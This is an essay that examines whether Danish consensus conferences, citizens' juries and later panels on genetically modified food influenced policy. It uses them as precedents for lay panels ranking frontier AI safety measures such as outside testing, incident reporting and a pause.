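# Consensus conferences and citizens' juries as precedents for public priorities on frontier AI safety: did lay rankings change policy?

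## How lay panels work and what it means for one to change policy

A mini-public is a small group of ordinary citizens that reflects the diversity of the population. Its members learn about a public issue, deliberate on it and report what they want done. Two of the best-known forms are the consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology first held in 1987, and the citizens' jury, which the American political scientist Ned Crosby devised in the 1970s. Governments, universities and charities have since used such panels to ask the public about gene technology, food, nanotechnology and energy.

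Legislators can choose among many safety measures for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These measures include outside testing, incident reporting, licensing and a pause in training. Legislators are unlikely to adopt them all at once, and a lay panel could tell them where to start. Several decades of panels on other technologies offer some evidence on whether legislators would act on its advice. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing what the panels did, what they produced and what would count as a change in policy.

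### The Danish consensus conference

The Danish parliament set up the Board of Technology in 1985 to stimulate public debate about new technologies. The Board adapted its conferences from a 1977 American format in which experts met to assess medical technologies. Hendriks explains in *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (2005) that the Danes changed the format radically by putting lay people at the centre. Their first conference dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. The Board's *Consensus Conference* lists 22 conferences by 2002, on subjects from food irradiation to road pricing.

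Preparation takes about half a year. A planning group of five or six people with differing views checks the briefing material and draws up a list of possible experts. The organisers then write to a random sample of citizens, which numbers 1,000 in the Board's description and 2,000 in a practitioners' manual from UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University. They pick about 14 of those who apply, with as wide a mix as possible of age, gender, education, occupation and region. In earlier years, according to the Context Institute, the Board advertised in newspapers, and volunteers sent in a letter about themselves and their reasons for applying. Under either method, panellists are people willing to give up several weekends, and 14 people are too few to represent a country statistically.

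At the first preparatory weekend the members get to know one another, hear an introduction to the subject and sort their concerns into six to eight themes. At the second, about a month later, they turn the themes into precise questions and choose which experts should answer them. If the list of experts lacks the kind they want, the organisers look for one. A facilitator with no expertise in the subject helps the group but gradually hands more of the running to its members. The members therefore set the agenda. A ministry that convened such a panel on AI might want advice about testing and find that the members preferred to discuss who owns the models.

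The conference is public and usually lasts three days. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts answer the panel's questions, and presentations and cross-examination can take six to eight hours. That evening, the panel lists what the experts left unanswered. It puts these points to the experts the next morning, when the audience may also ask questions. The citizens then withdraw with the facilitator and a scribe to write their report, often working into the early hours. They look for wording that everyone can accept. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a critical evaluation of the format, describes this consensus as the product of deliberation rather than a majority vote or a negotiation.

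On the last day, the panel members read the report aloud to the experts, politicians and journalists. The experts may correct only factual errors. *Deliberative Impacts* (Goodin and Dryzek, 2006) describes a four-day version that ends with a press conference, after which the Board organises local debates around the country. Members of parliament receive the report with the experts' papers. Hendriks put the cost of one conference at $70,000 to $200,000.

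### The citizens' jury

Crosby devised the citizens' jury in 1971 while writing a doctoral dissertation on social ethics. According to the Jefferson Center's *Our History*, he wanted a process that would enhance reason and empathy when citizens discussed a policy or evaluated candidates. He founded the Center in 1974 to refine the method and ran the first jury that year.

A sponsor commissions a jury and receives its result. The jurors must answer a "charge" of one or more questions. The UNU-CRIS manual advises no more than three, including sub-questions. Project staff draft the charge with the sponsor and an advisory committee before the jurors arrive, so the sponsor has more say over the subject than in the Danish model.

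The staff then survey a random sample by telephone, by post or in person, and select from the willing respondents to fill quotas for age, education, gender, place of residence and race. They often add a sixth quota, which can be based on an opinion. The manual's example is views on European monetary union; a jury on AI might use how worried people were about the technology beforehand. The Jefferson Center's *Components of a Citizens Jury* recommends 15 to 24 jurors, though the Center has worked with as few as 12. Jurors receive a stipend, and two or three alternates stand by on the first morning.

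Hearings last three to six days. Neutral witnesses explain the vocabulary and the history of the problem, and advocates argue for particular answers. At least half of the scheduled time goes to the jurors' questions. Advocates give the jury a consistent case for and against, but they make the hearing adversarial, and the jurors come to depend on their choice of witnesses and material. For less contentious subjects, the manual recommends that staff instead pick experts who can speak freely. At the end, the jurors deliberate for a day or more and decide by vote or consensus. Staff type up the conclusions for the jurors to approve or amend, and two jurors present the result at a news conference.

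Two larger formats recur in the literature. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of several hundred people before and after briefing and discussion, and publish the change in opinion. A citizens' assembly usually has 40 to 200 members and meets over a longer period. In 2004, for example, 160 citizens of British Columbia spent months considering their province's voting system.

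### Conditions, recommendations and rankings

A consensus conference produces a document that follows the panel's own questions and sets out what the members expect, what worries them, and what they would accept and on what terms. Goodin and Dryzek mention a 1992 Danish panel that deplored designing animals to suit the rigours of existing farming but endorsed genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. The panel distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable uses without ranking them by importance.

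Juries have left a similar record. A jury in West Yorkshire considered nanotechnology in 2005, and Nano Jury UK's *Our provisional recommendations* lists twenty proposals under headings such as health and energy, each labelled with its level of support. Six were "supported", four had support with some jurors uncertain, and ten had "weak support", meaning that only a minority backed them. Safety tests for manufactured nanoparticles and more openness about public research money are both in the top group, and the text does not rank one above the other. According to Soft Machines' blog post *Nanojury UK*, four jurors at the London launch singled out four proposals that they believed the whole jury felt most strongly about. This selection did not follow the recorded levels of support, since one of the four, on fair access to nano-medicines, had only the middle label in the provisional text.

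Few lay panels on record have ranked options in order of priority. Most have produced conditions and lists of demands instead. Jacquet and Van der Does (2020) point out in *Deliberation and Policy-Making* that some panels produce only a list of abstract values or an aggregated vote.

Organisers who want a panel to rank options have to build ranking into the procedure. Members can agree on a ranking in discussion, vote, score each option, or compare the options two at a time. The UNU-CRIS manual suggests that a jury attach rankings, votes or lists of pros and cons to its answer, because sponsors often find this the most useful part. In German planning cells, groups of about 25 citizens work through an identical programme in parallel. A Bavarian project of 2001–2002 on consumer protection involved 425 people in 18 such groups and reserved the last of its 16 work units for a summary and priority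 setting. The conveners then combined the groups' results. Hendriks observes that reports compiled this way tend to be more quantitative and contain fewer qualifications than those citizens write themselves.

The counting rule matters too. Suppose that a panel of 15 ranks three safety measures as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
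| 6 | Pause in training | Incident reporting | Outside testing |
| 5 | Outside testing | Incident reporting | Pause in training |
| 4 | Incident reporting | Outside testing | Pause in training |

If only first choices count, the pause wins with 6 votes, followed by testing with 5 and reporting with 4. Comparing the options in pairs reverses the order. Reporting beats the pause by 9 to 6 and testing by 10 to 5, while testing beats the pause by 9 to 6. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second produces the same reversed order, with 19 points for reporting, 14 for testing and 12 for the pause.

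newDemocracy's *What is a Citizens' Jury?* recommends an 80% supermajority for final decisions. If every member endorses their top two choices, reporting gets 15 votes, testing 9 and the pause 6. Only reporting reaches the threshold of 12, so the panel recommends it but does not rank the three options. A sponsor who settles the rule after seeing the ballots can come close to choosing the winner.

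Each method has further weaknesses. Scores capture strength of feeling, but one juror's 7 may be another's 5, and in a group of 15 a few extreme scores move the average. Paired comparison is laborious because eight measures make 28 pairs. It can also produce majorities that prefer the pause to testing, testing to reporting, and reporting to the pause, so that no ranking satisfies every majority.

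### What counts as a change in policy

Jacquet and Van der Does reviewed 131 publications on how mini-publics affect policy-making and found that researchers meant three different things by an effect. In 105 publications, researchers checked whether decisions matched the panel's recommendations, and in 128 they checked whether politicians, officials or the public considered the panel at all. In only 16 did they look for structural change, meaning a lasting change in how policy-makers work. The same panel can have one kind of influence and lack another. A citizens' panel on energy and climate in Alberta got almost no press attention, yet the local council and its administration considered its report carefully.

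Most researchers who look for a match compare the panel's proposals with the text of later laws and plans, and record an uptake if a proposal appears there in whole or in part. This comparison requires judgment. If a panel asked for compulsory outside tests before a model's release, and parliament passed a law that encouraged developers to consider testing, one researcher could count that as a success and another as a partial uptake. Both might revise their verdict once they saw whether anyone enforced the law.

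Goodin and Dryzek distinguish eight routes to impact. Very occasionally a panel helps make policy. British Columbia's government promised to hold a referendum on whatever new voting system the citizens' assembly proposed, and it kept the promise, though the proposal narrowly failed. Far more often a panel gives advice that officials may take up or ignore. Panels can also inform public debate, and they can show a government whether the public would accept a plan, which Goodin and Dryzek call market testing. In New York, participants in a large public meeting about the World Trade Center site rejected all six proposed plans, and within weeks the planners set aside the programme behind them. Criticism elsewhere in the city was just as harsh, so it is hard to tell how much the meeting contributed.

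The other four routes are less direct. A panel may lend legitimacy to a contested decision. It may give its members the confidence to press for their proposals, as most members of the British Columbia assembly did in the referendum debate after their formal role had ended. It may subject officials to public questioning. Finally, it may resist co-option. Lay deliberation is hard to steer, and a government that convenes a panel to quieten its critics can end up with a report that agrees with those critics.

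This catalogue is useful, but so broad that almost any panel with an audience will count as having had some impact. In 2020, the Belgian political scientists Julien Vrydagh and Didier Caluwaerts proposed a stricter scheme for judging whether a panel changed a decision. It starts from what the decision-makers wanted before the panel met. *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation* (Vrydagh, 2022) sets out the scheme's five kinds of influence. The examples below are invented and involve an AI ministry.

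- Continuing: the ministry has already announced compulsory incident reporting, the panel asks for it, and the ministry goes ahead.
- Enriching: the panel also wants the public to see the incident reports, and the ministry adds a clause on publication.
- Innovating: the ministry had no plans for whistleblowers, the panel proposes legal protection for them, and the ministry writes it into the bill.
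- Shifting: the ministry meant to leave outside testing voluntary, the panel wants it compulsory, and the ministry changes course.
- Inhibiting: the ministry planned to exempt models that companies use only internally, the panel gives the idea no support, and the ministry drops it.

### What would the sponsor have done anyway?

A panel's effect is the difference between the policy that followed it and the policy that would have followed without it. Nobody can observe the second policy, so researchers have to reconstruct it from party programmes, published plans and interviews. Vrydagh recommends using documents and interviews together, because a match between two texts doesn't show that one influenced the other.

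Even in the most celebrated cases, it is hard to show that a panel changed policy. Goodin and Dryzek credit Danish conferences with influencing several laws, including limits on genetic screening by employers and insurers, but concede that a sceptic could attribute the same laws to existing government policy. Jacquet and Van der Does cite a study of a Canadian deliberative poll on energy, which found that later policy reflected the participants' recommendations but resulted from bargaining among politicians and stakeholders, with only marginal influence from the poll. In Brussels, most of the proposals that policy-makers adopted from a citizens' panel on mobility already fit their agenda.

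Sometimes a sponsor commits beforehand to how it will respond to a jury's recommendations. newDemocracy, an Australian foundation, considers a public response the least a sponsor can promise, a trial of the recommendations better, and an agreement to implement them best. But when New South Wales financed a jury on deposits for drink containers, the beverage industry reportedly obtained a commitment from the premier not to legislate, regardless of what the jurors recommended.

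The clearest evidence that a panel made a difference comes from cases where the sponsor had published a plan and then departed from it. In 1999 the health authority in Leicester, England, proposed to turn Glenfield, one of the city's three hospitals, over to planned care and move its heart unit elsewhere. A petition against this collected 150,000 signatures. A citizens' jury sat for four days in March 2000 and accepted the idea of a planned-care hospital but chose a different site, which the authority adopted. In Vrydagh and Caluwaerts's terms this was a shifting influence. A senior administrator later said that without the jury "we would not have got through". But the petition had already made the original plan very difficult to carry out, and the authority might have abandoned it anyway.

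Vrydagh (2023), in *Unravelling a Mystery*, concludes from the literature on policy change that mini-publics are neither necessary nor sufficient for large reforms, and can be expected to bring one about only if their recommendations fit the decision-makers' own agenda. If that is right, continuing influence will be the most common result. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the sponsor may have ignored the panel and carried on, or the panel's support may have saved a plan that opponents would otherwise have defeated.

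### Safety measures that a panel could rank

For frontier AI, the starting point is the law as of December 2026. According to the trade publication The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

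At the federal level there are only proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three main ones before Congress, which are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. In the European Union, the AI Act has given the Commission powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

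A Californian panel that ranked incident reporting first would be asking for something the state already has, while a panel advising the US Congress that did the same would be asking for a national rule. A call for a pause would go beyond every law in the table that is now in force.

| Safety measure | Legal standing, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published safety framework | In force in California; in New York from January 2027 |
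| Incident reporting | In force in California, within 15 days; in New York from January 2027, within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | In force in California |
| Annual independent audit | Illinois law, with audits from 2028 |
| Government evaluation of models | In force in the EU; part of all three US federal proposals |
| Government power to keep a dangerous model off the market | In force in the EU, where the Commission can restrict market access; part of all three US federal proposals |
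| Approval before release (licensing) | Proposed in the MONITOR Act |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities, which could include a pause | Proposed in the SAFE AI Act draft, as a power for the government |

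## Denmark: what legislators said and what Parliament did

Danish legislators have had more experience with consensus conferences than legislators anywhere else. Seifert (2006), in *Local steps in an international career*, lists 23 Danish conferences between 1987 and 2003, and no more than five in any other country. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, studied their impact on parliament and public debate. He surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and reported a representative opinion poll of public awareness of the conferences.

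In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, Sclove (2010) reports that the members of Parliament he interviewed generally liked the consensus conference process. Several eagerly took down conference reports they kept on their office shelves. Sclove also cites opinion surveys from 1995 in which about 35% of Danes were familiar with the conferences.

Answers like these are good evidence that members knew about the panels and took some interest in them, which sponsors cannot assume. Goodin and Dryzek mention a British deliberative poll on health policy that its own presenters could not remember a couple of years later. A report kept on a member's shelf is better evidence than praise in an interview, because the member chose to keep it.

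Self-reports are much weaker evidence about decisions. A member who has opposed food irradiation for years may quote a panel that agrees with her and sincerely remember it as an influence. Members who like the conferences are probably more inclined to return a questionnaire about them, and a politician risks nothing by praising ordinary citizens to a researcher.

In the survey, roughly two in three Danes were still unfamiliar with the conferences after eight years and about a dozen panels, and the rest did not necessarily know what any panel had recommended. A member of Parliament who ignored a report therefore ran little risk that voters would notice.

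Joss argued that lay participation should help elected institutions assess technology rather than take over the task, and that it is more likely to be effective where it connects with a strong and articulate civil society.

### Three decisions from the late 1980s

Writers who believe that the conferences changed Danish policy tend to give the same three examples. Parliament left genetically modified animals out of the first national biotechnology research programme, banned food irradiation except for dry spices, and limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance. Goodin and Dryzek quote all three from an earlier article by Sclove, so the two accounts are one piece of evidence. Sclove is also an advocate of such panels. He initiated the first American adaptation of the format in 1997, and his 2010 report argues for making them a regular part of technology assessment in the United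 States. Seifert quotes Steve Rayner's 2003 complaint that nearly all evaluations of public participation come from the organisers or from social scientists who sympathise with them.

The research programme is the easiest of the three to check, because some of the parliamentary papers are public. The education minister, Bertel Haarder, tabled a motion for it in Folketinget, the Danish parliament, on 13 November 1986. The motion, *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (Folketinget, 1986), called on the government to start the programme early in 1987 and to fund basic research and work of commercial interest. The lay panel on gene technology in industry and agriculture met in 1987, and parliament held its final debate on the motion on 21 May that year. If the panel influenced that vote, it must have reported before then.

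In the final debate, the member Jytte Hilden complained that the minister had invited applications for the money and closed the deadline before parliament had seen the proposal (Folketinget, 1987). She thought many researchers must feel cheated. Hilden also welcomed support for work of social importance without direct commercial value, and mentioned ecological research and developing countries. The committee that examined the motion had its own priorities. In its report, also from Folketinget, it backed proposals for "green centres" and pressed the minister about companion programmes that three experts had suggested in January 1986.

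Members were therefore already moving the programme away from purely commercial aims, and the exclusion of animals may have been part of a wider bargain. The panel could still have supplied the argument for excluding them. In Vrydagh and Caluwaerts's terms, the panel's influence would be inhibiting if the minister had planned to fund animal work but dropped the plan because of the panel, and continuing if he had never planned to fund it.

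The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology*, which relies on a 1995 account by Grundahl, reports that the panel advised against government funding for genetic modification and that parliament endorsed this advice. But parliament did fund a biotechnology programme, and excluded only animals from it. If the Open University's summary is right, parliament followed only part of the advice.

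The panel on food irradiation met from 22 to 24 May 1989 at Christiansborg, the seat of parliament. The Board of Technology ran the conference with parliament's research committee, so some of the people who would receive the advice had helped to arrange it. Parliament then decided against irradiation for all foods except dry spices, and this was still Danish policy in the mid-1990s.

Here too the accounts of the panel's advice don't quite match the decision. According to the Open University, this panel also recommended that the government not fund the technology. Parliament prohibited irradiation, which is a much bigger step than refusing to pay for it, so on this account it went further than the citizens had asked. Members also had plenty of other advice to draw on, since the British Medical Association and committees of the Canadian and Australian parliaments had all published reports on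 irradiation in 1987 and 1988. Even so, this is the best of the three cases, because the panel dealt with a single technology, a parliamentary committee was involved from the start, and the decision went in the direction the panel wanted.

The evidence that conferences influenced the law is weakest for genetic screening. Sclove credits "conferences held in the late 1980s", but in his summary he names neither the panel nor the act. Seifert lists four conferences for 1987 to 1989, and the closest in subject is the 1989 conference on mapping the human genome. Its panel could well have worried about screening by employers and insurers. But to show that it influenced the law, someone would have to find the panel's recommendation, date the legislation and find out which parties already supported such limits.

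Goodin and Dryzek concede that nobody can prove decisive influence. Horst and Irwin (2010) go further in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, finding it "very hard" to identify recommendations from consensus conferences that went directly into Danish policy, though they add that the Board may have had wider influence through its other activities. The Open University overstates the case when it calls the Danish conferences' effects on policy unequivocal, because each of the decisions behind that claim has other plausible explanations.

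The dates make the two views easier to reconcile. All three of Sclove's examples come from the first four conferences, and none from the 19 that Seifert lists for 1990 to 2003. The early panels met during a broad public debate on biotechnology in Denmark, while parliament was still making its first decisions about it. Advice probably has more influence at that stage than after ministries and companies have settled into a policy. The US Congress may be at a similar stage with frontier AI.

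Danish legislators disregarded expert advisers as well as lay panels. Denmark's Council of Ethics, an expert committee established in 1987 to advise on new health technologies, often failed to reach agreement. Horst and Irwin report that when it did agree on a recommendation, policy-makers' most common response was to ignore it. The poor record of the later consensus conferences may therefore reflect how legislators treat advisory bodies in general as much as how they treat panels of citizens.

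### The 1992 panel and Novo Nordisk

The best-known Danish claim about a company comes from the 1992 conference on what the Board called "technological animals". The panel accepted genetic engineering for medicine but not to adapt animals to existing farming. Its members feared that patents would encourage people to treat animals purely as objects, and that people might one day be treated the same way. They thought modified animals released into the wild might displace other species or pass on unwanted traits, but saw no appreciable ecological hazard in keeping engineered cows in fenced fields. They supported freezing sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity.

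Novo Nordisk, a large Danish biotechnology company, re-evaluated its research strategy after the panel reported. Sclove, quoted by Goodin and Dryzek, adds that the firm now wanted to concentrate on work more likely to win public approval, such as using animals to produce drugs for severe human illnesses. This fits the distinction the panel drew. A representative of Danish industry described a similar benefit more generally, saying that product developers had "worked in a more critical environment" and could therefore foresee some objections and improve their products early.

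The sequence suggests that the panel caused the change but does not establish it. Novo Nordisk already made medicines and had good commercial reasons to prefer drugs to farm animals. It could also have learned from newspapers or its own market research that the public disliked engineered livestock. Stronger evidence would be an internal plan for farm animals that the company abandoned after reading the report. Sclove still reported in 2010 that the company re-evaluated its strategy, but no longer described what it decided to do instead.

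If the panel did influence the company, it did so without a new law or ministry order. The company only had to conclude that some products would be hard to sell. A lay panel on AI could influence developers in the same way if they expected their customers or future regulators to share the panel's objections.

### The 1999 conference on genetically modified food

Fourteen citizens met from 12 to 15 March 1999 to consider genetically modified food. *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (Gakhal and Chen, 2020) summarises the panel's report. The panel saw few or no direct advantages in such food at the time but thought some might emerge as the technology developed. It rejected a complete ban and asked for very strict regulation, with risk assessments and effective controls before anyone tested or produced modified organisms.

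The members looked well beyond food safety and wanted full information for consumers, rules to prevent monopolies, and good access to modified plants for developing countries. They also recommended more public money for research, so that the authorities approving and inspecting the products would have as much expertise as the manufacturers. A panel on frontier AI could easily make the same request, since a regulator evaluating a model needs staff who understand it as well as the developer's staff do.

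Gakhal and Chen state that there is no information on how later policies incorporated these recommendations. Yet the form at the top of their entry has "yes" marked for evidence of impact, and the type of change recorded is in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. A researcher who counted the "yes" answers in such a database would conclude that the panel had worked, even though the text gives no reason to think it changed any rule.

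The absence of a trace is weak evidence either way. Strict regulation with labelling is a broad request that many governments might have adopted without consulting anyone. The demand for more research money for the authorities would be a better test, because a researcher could compare budgets before and after 1999 and ask officials what prompted any increase.

A later Danish panel was more favourable. According to Participedia, a citizens' jury of 16 people met from 28 April to 2 May 2005 to consider new genetically modified plants. Most members welcomed the plants' possibilities and financial potential and recommended growing them in Denmark under strict control. They wanted careful groundwater checks, product labels, and no more pollution from plants grown for industrial use than from conventional production. It is unclear whether this advice affected policy either.

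The 1999 and 2005 panels both wanted strict rules and information for consumers, but the 1999 panel was more doubtful that modified crops were worth having. The 2005 jury considered newer plants, including some for industrial use, and it had different members and a different format. Any of these differences could explain the change.

### Why legislators paid attention

The Danish Board of Technology was well placed to get parliament's attention. It advised parliament and government, and it chose subjects that parliament would soon have to consider. The final sessions of its conferences often took place in the parliament building, where members could attend. The gene therapy conference of September 1995 met in a Copenhagen theatre. The Board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* presents the panel's views as a contribution to upcoming decisions in parliament. One of the panel's questions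 was whether Denmark should allow gene therapy at all.

According to Sclove, the Board also tried to avoid subjects that were too narrow for a consensus conference, such as the toxicity of a single chemical, or too broad, such as a national environmental strategy. By this standard, "AI safety" would probably be too broad for one panel, and a question such as who should test models before their release would be more suitable. A wider Board of Representatives met twice a year, once to discuss the coming year's projects and once to evaluate completed ones. According to the Co-Intelligence Institute's *The Danish Board of Technology*, its members could suggest projects and give feedback but could not make decisions.

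Parliament and the political parties were expected to respond explicitly to a panel's recommendations, although, as Goodin and Dryzek note, no law required them to. This expectation has some force because a party that rejects a proposal in public has to give a reason, which journalists and the panel's members can then question. But a party can also reply by thanking the citizens, without changing its policy.

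The Board also subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A 1991 European Commission study found that more Danes understood and supported their country's biotechnology policies than did citizens of other European countries, a finding Sclove links to these debates and the conferences. The debates may have contributed, but Danes may also have supported the policies simply because the policies were cautious. A comparison between countries at one point in time cannot separate these explanations.

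Horst and Irwin trace the Danish respect for lay opinion to a much older tradition, which they illustrate with the priest and politician N.F.S. Grundtvig (1783–1872). Grundtvig distrusted the narrow learning of the universities and promoted "folk high schools", where ordinary people would learn through conversation about the practical life of the nation. The Danish word for this ideal is *folkelig*, roughly "popular, common and unpretentious". On this view, ordinary people can judge what is good for the whole community, while experts see only their own part of it. Critics of science and technology took up the idea from the late 1960s, and it shaped the institutions that Denmark set up in the 1980s.

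This background helps to explain why Danish politicians found it natural to listen to 14 citizens on gene technology. It also gave citizens the confidence to challenge specialists, as a 2003 panel did when it questioned environmental economists about the assumptions behind their methods. Horst and Irwin warn that other countries cannot import the format and expect the same results, because it depended on the culture around it. Joss's point about civil society leads to a similar conclusion, that a panel's report has more influence when unions, campaign groups and local associations are ready to argue about it.

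Horst and Irwin argue that the conferences should not be judged mainly by their effect on policy, since they also expressed an ideal of Danish democracy. That may be a good reason to hold them, but it is little help to a legislator who wants to know whether a panel's priorities on AI safety would affect the law.

### The end of the public Board

The same distrust of experts nearly led the government to close the Board in 2002. In his New Year's speech, the new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked expert committees as "arbiters of taste" and warned of a "tyranny of experts" that threatened free popular debate. Three weeks later the government published a list of committees it intended to close. The list included the Board, although it existed to give ordinary citizens a voice.

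The Board survived, but Horst and Irwin report that its funding was cut substantially over the decade before 2010, and the Board felt that policy-makers and the public were paying it less attention. At the time of their article, its most recent consensus conference had been in 2005, as part of a European project with outside funding. It had no plans for another, but still used other methods of consultation.

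In 2011 the government dissolved the Board. A private body, the Danish Board of Technology Foundation, succeeded it, and Gakhal and Chen report that the Foundation has continued to use consensus conferences. However, the Foundation does not have the Board's official position as an adviser to parliament.

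## Case studies on genetically modified food outside Denmark

By the end of 1999, other countries had held at least 19 consensus conferences on the Danish model, ten of them about genetically modified (GM) crops or food. Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, doubt that this showed a new enthusiasm for public participation. Denmark had held its first panel while many choices about the technology were still open. Most panels in other countries met after GM soya and maize reached the world market in 1996, and governments turned to them to get out of a public controversy.

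The table compares five exercises. The last, "GM Nation?", was a national debate in Britain, and only a small part of it was a mini-public.

| | UK, 1994 | France, 1998 | Australia, 1999 | Belgium, 2003 | "GM Nation?", UK, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A research council | The government | The Australian Museum | A federal minister, her ministry and a foundation | The government, at arm's length |
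| Citizens | 16 | 14 | 14 | About 20, in two towns | 77 in ten groups, plus anyone who came to about 675 open meetings |
| Stage of policy | Before large-scale growing anywhere | After approval of one GM maize | A month before ministers considered two GM foods | During an EU freeze on new approvals | Before a decision on commercial growing |
| Main advice | Go ahead, with controls and labels | Go ahead on conditions; some members wanted a moratorium | No new releases before an independent regulator exists | Judge each crop separately; set up a compensation fund | Caution, and no early growing |
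| Later decision | None linked to the panel | Two more maize lines approved, a moratorium on crops such as oilseed rape | A regulator, GM foods on sale, broad labelling | None linked to the panels | One maize approved, but never grown commercially |
| Best evidence on influence | Against: no decision-maker had asked for advice | Against: the policy was much the same before the panel met | For: the regulator resembles the panel's main proposal | Against: no trace of an effect | Mixed: growing did not start, but for other reasons too |

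### Britain in 1994

The Science Museum in London organised the first British consensus conference, on plant biotechnology, in November 1994, with money from the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, which funds work in the field. The 16 panel members gave the technology qualified support and asked for clear labels and firm regulation.

The conference was well timed, since large-scale growing was still two years away. But no ministry had asked for the advice, so none had to answer it. In a 1995 analysis of the conference, Derrick Purdue asked whether anyone was "obligated to pay attention to the consultation". Ankeny (2016), in *Inviting Everyone to the Table*, similarly writes that organisers of consensus conferences on food in general often did not tie them to a particular policy initiative, and that the conferences had no direct political influence that anyone could document.

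### France in 1998

The French government convened its panel to get out of a confused position on GM maize. In 1994 Ciba-Geigy, later part of Novartis, had applied through France to sell a GM maize called Bt176 throughout the European Union. Only France supported the application when EU ministers voted in June 1996, but the European Commission approved the maize that December. In February 1997 the French government unexpectedly allowed Bt176 to be sold but not grown in France. A new coalition of the left and the Greens took office a few months later. In November 1997 it lifted the ban on growing the maize and, in the same press release, promised a public debate on the Danish model. Eight campaign groups called this a "fait accompli".

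The conference also gave the government time while several other GM crops were waiting for French ratification and the United States was pressing Europe to accept its exports. Marris and Joly report that the government expected the panel to show the Americans that French opinion really was different, but feared that the Americans would not wait beyond July 1998. OPECST, a parliamentary office for technology assessment, therefore organised the conference in six months, half the usual time.

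In June 1998 the 14 citizens questioned 27 experts and spent 20 hours overnight writing their report. They accepted GM crops on conditions that included reliable labelling, separate supply chains, new liability laws, places for representatives of society in the regulatory system and more public research on ecological risks. They also opposed using antibiotic-resistance genes as markers in GM plants. Part of the panel wanted a moratorium until these conditions were met.

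On 30 July the government approved two more lines of GM maize and announced a two-year moratorium on crops such as oilseed rape, which can cross with other species. It promised labelling and a system for tracing GM plants. Against the panel's advice, it decided to judge plants with antibiotic-resistance genes case by case.

Marris and Joly found that these positions were essentially the same as those of November 1997, although the commitments on labelling and tracing went further. Senior civil servants told them that the panel had backed the government's position. In Vrydagh and Caluwaerts's terms, this is mostly continuing influence. The panel lent legitimacy to a policy that some people inside the government still opposed, but the government never replied to the panel's report.

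The influence on parliament is equally uncertain. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the member of parliament in charge of the conference, was also conducting his own inquiry, for which OPECST heard more than 200 people. He completed his report six days after the citizens submitted theirs. He agreed with most of their recommendations, but some of those involved doubted that he could have changed his mind in under a week.

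The wait for the panel may have mattered more than its advice. Policy was on hold for seven months and the outcome was uncertain. During that time, campaigners formed new organisations and coalitions, food retailers took clearer positions, and the national agricultural research institute published its first dossier on GM organisms.

### Did the conferences "technologize democracy"?

Some critics thought these panels could not have had much influence because the organisers had settled the important questions beforehand. In 1998, Les Levidow of the Open University argued that the British conference attempted to "technologize democracy" rather than democratize technology. He meant that it treated a political choice as a matter for science, in which experts supply the facts and citizens react to them. Levidow (2009), in *Democratizing Agri-Biotechnology?*, extended the criticism to other European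 exercises. In his view, they started from the assumption that agricultural biotechnology was progress and turned doubts about it into questions of regulation.

His clearest example is a German exercise of the early 1990s on herbicide-resistant crops, whose participants, about fifty in all, were mostly specialists and representatives of organisations. Environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds. The organisers refused, so the groups could only try to prove the crops were dangerous, and they eventually walked out. A panel on frontier AI would be in a similar position if its sponsor asked it how developers should test their next models but not whether they should build them.

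People who agree with Levidow can point to several choices by the French organisers. They kept campaigners and companies off the steering committee, and sent the panel's teachers a list of themes to cover, including any the teachers thought unimportant. Their announcement presented the conference largely as a way for experts to educate the public.

Goodin and Dryzek's point that lay deliberation is hard to steer partly answers Levidow, though they do not mention him. The French case supports their point, where citizens surprised the organisers by interrupting their teachers and sending experts back to questions the experts had avoided. Goodin and Dryzek add that even if a sponsor wins over a panel, it has not won over the rest of the public or the organised opposition.

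But a panel can be independent and still work within narrow limits. The French members dealt with the conditions for using GM crops and left the final outcome largely to consumer choice. They made no recommendation on patents, a central issue in many other countries. Levidow concedes that such exercises have helped hold governments to account for how they regulate the technology, though not for the decision to promote it. This seems true of the French case.

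### Australia in 1999 and Monsanto's change of approach

The Australian Museum brought 14 citizens together in Canberra in March 1999. The Sydney Morning Herald reported that health ministers were to consider the country's first two GM foods the following month. One came from soybeans that tolerate the herbicide Roundup, the other from cottonseed with a bacterial gene.

After questioning 13 experts, the panel described decision-making on GM organisms as "inaccessible and open to bias". It wanted a new statutory authority that would deliberate in public. According to a summary circulated by Renouf (1999), the panel also wanted the authority to be able to impose commercially significant penalties. The panel wanted regulation to stay with the Department of Health rather than move to the Department of Agriculture.

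Accounts differ on whether the panel called for a moratorium. Goodin and Dryzek write that it recommended caution but no ban or moratorium. According to newDemocracy, it wanted to pause new commercial releases and unlabelled imports until an independent Gene Technology Office existed. A researcher comparing public views on AI would have the same difficulty classifying a panel that opposed new training runs until a regulator was in place.

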